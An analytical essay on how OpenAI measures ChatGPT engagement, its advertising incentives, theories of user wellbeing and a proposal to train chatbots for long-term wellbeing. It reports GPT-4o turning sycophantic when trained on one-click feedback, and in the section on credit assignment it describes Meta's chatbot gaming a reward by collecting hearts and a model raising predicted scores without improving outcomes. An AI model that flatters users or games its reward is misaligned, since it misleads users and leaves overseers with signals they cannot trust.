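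Turley also described OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back, at some cost, for paying users who missed it, even though usage was growing well after GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. He said that decisions driven by very near-term metrics usually "run a product into the ground". This is fair evidence that OpenAI doesn't decide by usage metrics alone. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept less use for the sake of wellbeing, since restoring a model that people were attached to was also a way to keep them as customers.

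Staff can use "healthy engagement" to choose between versions only if they can tell healthy return visits from unhealthy ones, which they can't do just by counting visits.

### A model of users who disagree with themselves

Social media platforms have long inferred what people want from their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how this inference fails. The model assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only their behaviour. A company could therefore make the same mistake even if its goals were aligned with its users'.

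They start with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it away.

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. The user's impulsive self reacts first, and if an item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user continues to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the user's reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user actually wants.

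While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and each costs it W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. A session therefore has two parts. The part the user wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then comes an overrun of p/(1 − p) items, in which the impulsive self keeps going and the user gains nothing while still paying W for each item. Adding the parts gives the average session length T and the average net benefit S:

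T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self stays away and the platform gets no visit at all.

Take v = 1.4, W = 1 and q = 0.8, with no moreishness to begin with. The platform then makes one of two changes:

| | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer (q = 0.857) | 7 | 2.8 |
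| Content that is harder to put down (p = 0.667) | 7 | 0 |

Sessions grow from five items to seven in both cases, so the platform can't tell from session length whether it has made its users better off or eliminated their benefit. If it makes the content even slightly more moreish than in the last row, people abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

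Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that is hard to put down is often better too. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.4 + 0.5p. The user's benefit is then highest at p = 0.37, with sessions of 5.6 items and a benefit of 2.3. Session length is highest at p = 0.8, with nine items and no benefit. A platform that raised p to lengthen sessions would help its users at first, but would then raise it past the level that was best for them.

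A feed supplies the next item automatically, but ChatGPT users have to type something to continue. This probably reduces the time they spend beyond what they would choose on reflection. An answer that ends by offering to draft an email as well makes ChatGPT more like a feed, because the user need only type "yes". OpenAI's break reminder instead gives users a chance to reflect on whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues mention enforced breaks among the designs that their model can help analyse.

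The model partly supports OpenAI's use of return visits. It assumes that a user's reflective self decides whether to visit, so a visit shows that the user expects to gain from it, which a long session does not. Under these assumptions, it makes sense that OpenAI dropped time spent as a measure and kept return visits.

The support is limited, though, because a user comes back whether the expected benefit is 2.3 or 0.1, so a high return rate can occur with very little benefit. The model also assumes that people estimate their benefit accurately, but someone whose chatbot praises a poor business plan will overestimate the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the model leaves out addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gets from the next use or suffers without it. And if people open ChatGPT on impulse, the reflective self doesn't control their visits.

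Another difficulty is that the model holds W fixed. Suppose an evening with friends is worth 1 to someone and an evening with a chatbot is worth 0.8, so they see their friends. If the friendships fade and the alternative becomes an evening alone, worth 0.5, they turn to the chatbot and are right to do so. They visit more often, but their evenings are now worth 0.8 instead of 1. Even if the chatbot helped cause the friendships to fade, the company's figures would show only the increase in visits.

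Some people who lack good alternatives use chatbots for emotional support. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for this purpose at least once a week, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Several had given up therapy because of its cost, others did not want to burden their friends, and one wished for a person to talk to but didn't have one. They valued having a listener who was always available and didn't judge them. Many also worried about dependence or one-sided validation but kept using the chatbots.

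These users' return visits show that a chatbot was better than whatever else they could get, which was sometimes nothing. Compared with that, it may have done them a lot of good. Vecchione and colleagues recruited a small number of people who already relied on chatbots, so their study can't show how common such cases are. They also describe the chatbots as optimized for engagement, but interviews with users can't establish that, because it depends on what the companies do.

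### How OpenAI has used the measures

OpenAI began as a research organization and took some time to care about usage figures. In early 2023, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial, because some colleagues judged their work by how impressive it was and asked why it would matter whether people used it. OpenAI later bought the measurement company.

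By the end of 2024, Turley had written a strategy document that later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Futurism (2025) quotes its plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that "knows you, understands what you care about" and can help with nearly any task a capable person could do on a computer. Its examples include finding a home, joining a gym, buying gifts and managing a calendar. People would reach it through its own apps, by phone or email, or through other companies' products such as Siri.

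The passages that Futurism quotes from the heavily redacted document do not mention time spent. An assistant that runs errands could save people a lot of time, and it would also give them reasons to come back many times a week. The plan therefore closely fits the August 2025 post, since visits would be shorter and more frequent. But an assistant that holds someone's calendar and knows their tastes is also hard to replace. People might keep returning to it even after a rival had become better, so the return rate would partly reflect how hard it is to switch.

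In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

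This goal set a number and a deadline for one of the measures that OpenAI had publicly kept. OpenAI could meet it by attracting new people or by getting existing users to return more often, for example on an average of 3.15 days a week instead of three. Quicker and more accurate answers would help with either, and so might a warmer personality. The memo is more than ordinary business planning because Turley was describing a model that OpenAI had deliberately made less validating, and treating users' cooler response to it as an urgent problem.

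On 1 December 2025, Altman moved OpenAI to "code red". Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows* says the company uses yellow, orange and red for increasing levels of urgency. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other work, including advertising. OpenAI was putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of a new source of income, at least for a few weeks.

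Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman also asked in the memo for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. These signals include the one-click feedback that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Relying on that feedback had also raised daily active users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. They write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now get its benefits.

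The blogger ziyunli quotes more of the same article in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into training signals. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular.

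If this account is right, OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to bring people back without including return visits in the reward. It could reward the answers people preferred, see daily use rise, and do more of the same. The account also gives some reason to doubt that return visits show usefulness, because use rose sharply while the model's scores on tests of science and reasoning hardly improved. However, clearer explanations or a more patient manner could make ChatGPT more useful without raising those scores.

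Altman's memo also set a goal for user approval. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. LM Arena was previously called Chatbot Arena, where voters tended to favour answers that agreed with users, even users who were wrong about morality or relationships.

OpenAI also aimed to reach one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025, but it missed that goal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that the company had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 and was still struggling to keep subscribers.

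### Advertising and what it pays for

When Turley told Heath that OpenAI had no reason to maximize the time people spent in ChatGPT, the product had no ads. He described an "extremely simple" business model in which the product is free and people who like it subscribe. He would not rule out ads, but he thought ChatGPT appealed to people because it gave them the best answer with no other party involved. By then, OpenAI had hired Fidji Simo to run its applications business. According to Digiday, she had earlier led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed.

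In January 2026 Simo announced that OpenAI would test ads, in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). They would appear below answers for adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. The more expensive subscriptions would stay free of ads. OpenAI published five principles with the plan:

- **Mission alignment:** advertising serves OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
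- **Answer independence:** ads do not influence answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid version without them.
- **Long-term value:** "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also puts users' trust and experience above revenue.

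The sentence about time spent is firmer than the August 2025 version, which only ranked time below other things. But none of the five principles mentions return visits, messages or daily active users, and advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to want more of all three.

The two versions of ChatGPT from earlier show why. Suppose people get five answers per visit, OpenAI places an ad under one answer in five, and advertisers pay two cents for each ad shown. Version A, with three visits a week, earns six cents per user each week, and Version B, with six visits, earns twelve. For a million users, that is $60,000 a week from Version A and $120,000 from Version B. A subscriber on a plan without ads pays the same in either case. OpenAI could keep the exact terms of its promise about time, with sessions of ten minutes or less, and still earn twice as much from the version that people open twice as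 often.

The promise to put trust and experience above revenue goes further, because it sets the priority when they conflict. It would rule out, for example, an extra ad that earned money but made ChatGPT worse to use. It less clearly rules out Version B, whose users may trust and enjoy it. The Model Spec also has a clause on revenue and time on site, but the Spec governs how the model behaves, not how the company chooses between versions.

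OpenAI also said that during the ad test it would show no ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. This weakens the incentive to encourage more use where it would be most troubling, since a conversation about depression earns no ad revenue directly. It can still lead to ad revenue if the user goes on to ask about another topic, such as holidays.

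The ads began in February 2026. In late March, OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. It then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These early results came from the company's own data, and a gradual change in the product would not show up in a few weeks.

By 31 August the advertising business had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A run rate projects recent revenue over a year, so about $83 million in one month would be enough to reach $1 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August. In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the run rate at $2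 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher figure may not last.

Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that money on this scale could weaken the principles. According to Communicate's summary, Hitzig compares OpenAI to Facebook, where commercial pressure gradually changed the rules that had protected users. This is a forecast, and OpenAI could prove it wrong by turning down revenue when its principles require it. So far it could afford to, since it has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, and even at the Cyber Monday pace a full year of advertising would bring in less than a tenth of that.

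## Wellbeing: what leaving a user better off could mean

To tell healthy return visits from unhealthy ones, a company needs some idea of what is good for the user. OpenAI gave three such ideas in its August 2025 post but did not say which takes priority when they conflict. It said that it cares whether people leave "having done what you came for", that it wants to help them "thrive in all the ways you want", and that it asks whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support.

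| Formula | Who judges | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Done what you came for | The user | One session |
| Thriving in the ways you want | The user, looking at their life as a whole | Months or years |
| Reassured about someone we love | OpenAI's staff | Not stated |

Suppose a man comes home at midnight, furious with his manager, and asks ChatGPT for a resignation letter. ChatGPT writes a good one in a minute, and he sends it. He has done what he came for. Whether he thrives depends on things he can't know yet, such as how soon he'll find another job. His sister would probably have liked ChatGPT to suggest waiting until morning.

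The examples in OpenAI's post are easier cases. Someone preparing for a tough conversation with their boss gets practice scenarios or a pep talk. Someone with lab results gets an explanation and questions to take to a doctor, and someone who feels stuck gets help thinking clearly. None of these people wants anything that might be bad for them, so all three formulas lead to the same answer.

### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

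Philosophers have long argued about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides their answers into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories. The differences matter for a chatbot. Suppose a retired teacher has written a weak novel that only a few friends will ever read, and asks ChatGPT whether it is good.

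For a hedonist, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured a pleasure mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it is. A hedonist chatbot would warn someone against opening a doomed café, because the pain of the losses would far outweigh the pleasure of an evening's praise. But the novelist may never find out the truth. If she doesn't, false praise could please her for years without causing her any pain, and a hedonist chatbot should probably lie to her.

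Many people will think this is wrong. Robert Nozick made a similar point by imagining a machine that gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that it isn't real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not merely feel that we have. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from writing if they value it for its own sake, which would explain why the machine seems unappealing. The encyclopedia warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one example.

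On a desire theory, people are better off when they get what they want. If the teacher wants to have written a good novel, praise doesn't fulfil that desire, but criticism might help her write one. If she mainly wants to share a hobby, ChatGPT has less reason to list the book's faults.

Desire theories owe much of their influence to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people reveal by their choices. OpenAI does something similar when it infers from return visits that ChatGPT is useful. Philosophers have found several problems with this approach:

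- **The angry adolescent:** A boy's mother forbids him to go to a nightclub, and he wants to shoot himself to get back at her. Fulfilling his strongest current desire would plainly be bad for him, so a desire theory has to consider his whole life.
- **The addictive drug:** Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more of it every morning. Someone who takes it fulfils an extra desire each day, yet seems to gain nothing. A chatbot like this would have an excellent daily return rate. One solution is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.
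- **The orphan monk:** A young man brought up in a monastery can stay or become a cook or a gardener outside. He chooses to stay because he has no idea what the other lives are like. This suggests that the desires that matter are those people would have if they knew the facts.
- **The grass-counter:** A brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, and others take the case as a reason to reject desire theories.

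On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in their own right, not only because they bring pleasure or fulfil desires. If achievement is on the list, ChatGPT should help the teacher see what is wrong with her novel, even if she enjoys it less afterwards. Critics call these theories élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. A hybrid theory avoids this implication by counting knowledge or friendship as a benefit only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

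OpenAI's phrase "done what you came for" is closest to a theory of wellbeing based on present desires. "Thrive" sounds like an objective list theory, but adding "in all the ways you want" makes wellbeing depend on what people want for their lives. The test about a loved one resembles the philosopher Stephen Darwall's proposal that something is good for a person if, insofar as we care about her, we ought to want it for her sake. But OpenAI's test depends on what its staff feel rather than what they ought to want. A hedonist and a perfectionist (someone who thinks a good life develops human abilities) could love the same person and be reassured by different answers.

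### A lonely user and a student in a hurry

A widower might talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night, enjoy it and want nothing to change. He does what he came to do every time, and he says he is thriving. His daughter may be glad he has company in the evenings, or worried that he no longer sees anyone.

A hedonist would compare the pleasure a user gets from chatting with the pleasure he would get from doing something else. Suppose an evening of chatting gives him 2 units of pleasure. If he joined a choir instead, he would lose 1 unit on each of the first ten evenings because he was nervous, then gain 4 on every evening after that. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on when someone measures his pleasure.

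| Evenings so far | Total pleasure from chatting | Total pleasure from the choir |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 28 | 6 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 120 | 190 |

A survey would strongly favour the chatbot after two weeks, but would favour the choir after two months. The choir might also not suit him. If he quit after ten evenings and went back to chatting, he would have 90 units after 60 evenings, 30 fewer than if he had never tried it. Over that period, the choir is worth trying if he has more than a 30% chance of liking it. He can probably estimate that chance better than ChatGPT can.

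His present desires are a reason to leave him alone. Like the monk, he might choose differently if he knew what he was missing. But under the informed desire theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, getting something benefits people only if they actually want it. Pushing him into a choir he doesn't want to join would therefore do him no good, though telling him about it might lead him to want to join. On an objective list theory that includes friendship, his life may lack something important however content he is.

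All three theories would allow ChatGPT to mention the choir and drop the subject if he isn't interested. It is harder to say whether ChatGPT should bring up the choir again a month later. OpenAI now treats attachment that harms a user's relationships as a safety concern, but his enjoyment of the chats doesn't by itself show that they are harming his relationships.

A student might paste a chemistry problem into ChatGPT wanting the answer without the lesson. "Done what you came for" is ambiguous in her case, because she wants an answer tonight but also wants to pass an exam in June. If ChatGPT just gives her the answer every night, it will fulfil 50 small desires and perhaps frustrate the one she cares about most. A hedonist would reach a similar conclusion if failing the exam would make her miserable.

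Most objective-list theories of wellbeing include knowledge, but this doesn't mean ChatGPT should always teach. A user may need the answer for a form she will never fill in again, or she may want to spend the evening practising the piano. ChatGPT could give her the answer, point out the step people usually get wrong, and offer to explain it. A company that counts messages would have its own reason to prefer a long lesson, so withholding the answer isn't necessarily a sign of concern for her education.

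### "Should I break up with my boyfriend?"

OpenAI chose this question to illustrate how ChatGPT should handle personal challenges by "guiding—not deciding". It wrote that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. It said new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

This conflicts with "done what you came for". A user who asks a yes-or-no question and gets several questions back hasn't received what they asked for. OpenAI is putting the quality of the user's decision ahead of their immediate request, and there are good reasons for that. ChatGPT has heard only one side of the story, and the user will have to live with the result. Making such a decision oneself may also be part of a good life, as philosophers who put autonomy on their lists believe.

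The rule is less convincing when the facts are clear. If a user says her boyfriend hits her, a good friend would tell her she is in danger and help her find somewhere safe to go, rather than give her a balanced list of pros and cons. Questions can also steer people. "When were you last happy with him?" and "What would you miss about him?" may lead the same person to different decisions, so ChatGPT can strongly influence the outcome without giving an answer.

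On 29 November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document, shared by an employee, about advice of this kind. Faisal (2026) summarizes the story in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. This means that about one in fourteen of all ChatGPT conversations seeks advice on an interpersonal problem.

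OpenAI's Model Behavior team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and found that ChatGPT could escalate a user's emotions, start analysing a situation before it had enough context, and sound certain about things nobody can know, such as whether a former partner will love the user again. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their assistants can inflame tensions with overly categorical advice.

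The review suggests that ChatGPT did not reliably behave as OpenAI had said it should. Faisal does not date the review, so it may partly describe older models. Its findings also don't mean that such advice usually does harm. The Times also spoke to a couple who use ChatGPT as a mediator when their arguments get heated, because it slows the conversation down. They have an advantage over the person asking about a boyfriend, since both of them can give ChatGPT their side.

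Nearly 16 months after it announced the new behaviour, OpenAI told the Times that it was working with mental-health experts on an evaluation of how new versions of ChatGPT answer difficult questions about relationships, a large category of personal advice. It did not say when the evaluation would be ready.

Graders could find all three faults by reading a conversation, without knowing what happened to the couple, which makes such an evaluation practical. But a model could pass by staying calm, asking for context and admitting uncertainty, and still leave people no better at making decisions. To find out whether the advice helped, OpenAI would have to ask users later.

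### Who is OpenAI to judge a good life?

Some people would rather OpenAI didn't try to leave users better off, because they worry about paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A chatbot could do this by lecturing people, withholding answers or steering them towards a life its maker approves of. The worry is greater for ChatGPT than for a doctor or a friend. A patient can ignore one doctor and find another, but OpenAI would apply its view to hundreds of millions of people, who disagree about marriage, work and what they owe their parents. If ChatGPT treats moving away from home as a sign of maturity, some families will regard that as bad advice.

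But training a chatbot without regard to wellbeing isn't neutral either. A company that trains it on thumbs-ups has in effect assumed that satisfying people's present desires is good for them, which is one of the more doubtful theories of wellbeing.

A view about wellbeing also doesn't by itself justify interference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can hold an élitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism. OpenAI could likewise choose between two versions of ChatGPT by finding out which leaves people better off, and still train both to respect users' decisions and avoid moralizing.

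That leaves the question of whose standard to use. One answer is to judge by what users would want if they were well informed and had time to reflect. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly treat the preferences of a user's reflective self as what the user really wants. This standard is less presumptuous than applying OpenAI's own values, but someone still has to work out what each user would want. OpenAI could ask users a week later whether they are glad they took ChatGPT's advice. Their answers would be useful, though ChatGPT may have influenced these users in the meantime.

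Another answer is to let users choose. The student could turn on a setting that makes ChatGPT explain before it answers, and turn it off when she is in a hurry. This works well for people who know what they want and think to look for the setting, but OpenAI still has to choose the default for everyone else.

A more cautious company could intervene only to prevent clear harm. Few people would object if ChatGPT refused to encourage a delusion. Anthropic, similarly, wants its chatbot Claude to direct people with suicidal thoughts towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends or family. A company that intervened only in such cases would need no theory of the good life, since hedonists and their critics agree about them. But it would be treating wellbeing only as a limit on what its chatbot may do, and its policy would not cover the widower, the student or most people with relationship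 problems.

### A proposal to train for wellbeing

In August 2026 four researchers at the University of Toronto and Purdue University proposed a more ambitious approach. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that every provider of large language models should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. The default could still rely on people's immediate preferences, which the researchers consider a reasonable objective for tasks like coding and summarizing.

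The paper counts a conversation as good for someone's wellbeing if it helps them function and live better in the long run, not just feel better at the time. It deliberately avoids committing to one philosophical theory. In the proposed mode, users would choose one of three roles for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it.

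These roles would settle some of the difficult cases. The student in a hurry can choose the concierge, and someone unsure about a relationship can choose the collaborator. Anderson and colleagues also want the mode to limit harm to other people, who have no say in the conversation, which would include the boyfriend in the break-up example.

The widower would probably never turn on such a mode, because he sees nothing wrong. And if most people kept the default, most of the 15% of conversations that seek life advice would still be with a model trained for immediate approval. The paper concedes that an opt-in doesn't remove all paternalism, since providers can steer people through defaults and labels.

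The main practical difficulty is measuring whether users are better off. The paper proposes asking volunteers about their lives days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would first use the results to evaluate models, and later to train them if the results prove valid.

| Proposed measure | What it would capture | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | How people judge their lives overall | The contented widower scores well, whatever he is missing |
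| PERMA Profiler | Several aspects of flourishing, including relationships and meaning | Someone has to choose the aspects and decide how much each matters |
| Later regret | Whether people wish they had acted differently | People who never learn that advice was bad don't regret it |
| Progress towards goals | Whether people get closer to what they set out to do | The goal itself may be a bad one |

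The two questionnaires could give different results for the widower, as the philosophical theories do. He might report high satisfaction with his life but few close relationships. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. "Engagement" here means absorption in an activity, not use of a product. A provider that chooses between the questionnaires is partly choosing a theory of wellbeing.

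Another problem with measuring regret is that the user may keep talking to the chatbot between getting its advice and answering the survey. A model that learned to lower regret could do so by giving better advice, or by consoling people afterwards and assuring them that they had no choice. It might also discourage worthwhile risks if people regret failed attempts more than things they never tried.

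Critics also object that such measures are too noisy. A chatbot is a small part of most people's lives, so a better version might raise average life satisfaction by only 0.02 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the effect in standard deviations, so this trial would need about 40,000 answers per group. If one person in 20 replies, OpenAI would have to ask about 800,000 people in each group, which it could do, though most researchers could not.

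But a large sample doesn't remove bias. If a bad version drives away its unhappiest users and they ignore the survey, the remaining answers will look better. Follow-up surveys also require a company to collect sensitive information about people's lives. Anderson and colleagues respond that companies should collect as little as possible, and only from volunteers. They add that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, that this can also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits it for such effects.

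Even a good measure would be hard to train on. If someone regrets a decision six weeks after a conversation with 30 replies, it isn't obvious which reply was at fault. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. The paper describes three ways to deal with it, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict outcomes that matter.
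2. Train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and use its predictions to score individual replies.
3. Compare whole conversations and reward the model for those that people later regretted less.

One version of the second method, potential-based shaping, gives each reply a score equal to the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted outcome starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls to 0.4 after an empty reassurance and rises to 0.7 after an honest question, so the two replies score −0.1 and +0.3. A later survey puts the actual outcome at 0.6, which adds a correction of −0.1. The total is 0.1, exactly the difference between the actual outcome and the first prediction:

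(0.4 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.6 − 0.5

The model's later replies don't change the first prediction, so the model can raise the total only by improving the outcome. It gains nothing by upsetting the user and then comforting them. But this protection depends on the survey. If the company relied on predictions alone to save money, the model could learn to raise the predictions without improving the outcome, just as Meta's chatbot learned to collect hearts by saying goodbye. The method also doesn't show whether regret was the right thing to measure.

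The researchers describe someone who keeps asking whether a person they like is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. After several weeks, the same answer may be keeping the user from facing the truth, but a rater who sees only one exchange would have no reason to mark it down. This example is the paper's best argument for looking beyond single replies, and it doesn't depend on any particular theory of wellbeing.

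Adding reminders, role settings and better instructions might be simpler than changing the model, and Anderson and colleagues expect such measures to help. But they also expect them to keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. OpenAI's experience partly supports this view, since a new system prompt was not enough to fix the April 2025 update.

The paper cites evidence that people readily follow advice from chatbots without becoming better off. This is a reason to try something else, but the researchers have not built the wellbeing mode they propose or shown that it would do better.

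### How Anthropic describes the same aim

Anthropic addresses engagement more directly in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. It says that Claude should hold people's interest only in the way a trusted friend who cares how they are doing would, and that people return to such friends because they get real value from them, not out of compulsion. OpenAI, by contrast, treats return visits themselves as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

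Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can then simply provide it. If they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. By the same test, Claude could give the student her answer tonight but would have reason not to give her one every night before the exam. Askell and colleagues want Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. That is a reasonable way to treat the widower, though it doesn't settle how often Claude should bring up the choir.

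The constitution also says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for them. Claude should draw instead on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. The constitution describes flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. All three would be bad under most theories of wellbeing, so Anthropic can discourage them without choosing between those theories.

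Anthropic says that its constitution is crucial to training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. But the passage on wellbeing includes no measure of whether users are better off. Anthropic hopes that people will leave "feeling better off", which flattery can also achieve. Like OpenAI's Model Spec, the constitution governs how a model behaves, not how the company chooses between versions.

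## Emotional reliance: how OpenAI defines and measures it

In October 2025, OpenAI set out what it counts as harmful attachment to ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes emotional reliance as a pattern of use in which someone shows possible signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

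On this definition, a person with strong feelings for ChatGPT must also lose something because of them, which implies a comparison with what they would otherwise have done. The widower who chats every night has lost time with others if he used to have dinner with his daughter on Fridays and now stays at home to chat, but not if he would have spent those evenings alone in front of the television. OpenAI can't use a transcript to distinguish these cases unless he mentions the dinners.

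### Liking, frequent use, attachment and addiction

Several nearby notions are easy to confuse with reliance, and a person can move from one to another.

| Notion | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Someone enjoys the chatbot | A cook is pleased with its recipes |
| Frequent use | Someone uses it a lot, for any reason | A programmer sends it 100 messages a day about code |
| Attachment | Someone has an emotional bond with it and would miss it | A nurse tells it about every night shift, and also has close friends |
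| Emotional reliance | The bond crowds out people, wellbeing or duties | The nurse stops answering her friends and misses shifts to keep chatting |
| Addiction | Someone can't control their use despite the harm | The nurse has deleted the app five times and reinstalled it each night in distress |

The programmer would score high on any measure of engagement but isn't emotionally reliant. The nurse might send far fewer messages than the programmer, even at her worst. Addiction also doesn't require affection, since someone could feel unable to stop generating stories with a chatbot they don't care about.

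Researchers disagree about whether chatbot addiction exists. A team at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online discussion boards, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to quit. The researchers connect this to what they call the "AI genie" phenomenon, in which people get exactly what they want with almost no effort. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) adds that some users felt anxious or upset when they tried to stop, and that their work, studies or relationships suffered. About 7% of the posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment. Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, calls AI addiction a growing problem and objects to some researchers' denial that it is real.

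Chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, and critics say there is too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences or can no longer function. Research is fragmented, and researchers need clearer definitions, as well as more experiments and long-term studies to establish causes.

Forum posts don't show how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused it. But repeated accounts of people trying and failing to stop are a good reason to investigate, and researchers have had little time to do studies that follow users for years.

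OpenAI does not need to prove that anyone is addicted to ChatGPT before discouraging it from telling lonely people that it is all they need. The dispute over addiction matters more for OpenAI's estimates of how many people are affected. Researchers still have no validated questionnaire that covers the whole phenomenon, so OpenAI has no accepted standard for checking its estimates.

### From an essay to a safety test

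OpenAI was using the term "emotional reliance" by August 2024. According to AllSides (2024), the company observed that people testing GPT-4o, which could speak aloud, seemed to form emotional bonds with it. One tester told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI warned that a model that completes tasks and remembers personal details is compelling to use but could also make people dependent. It later worked with MIT on research into such effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes part of that research, a four-week trial of 981 people.

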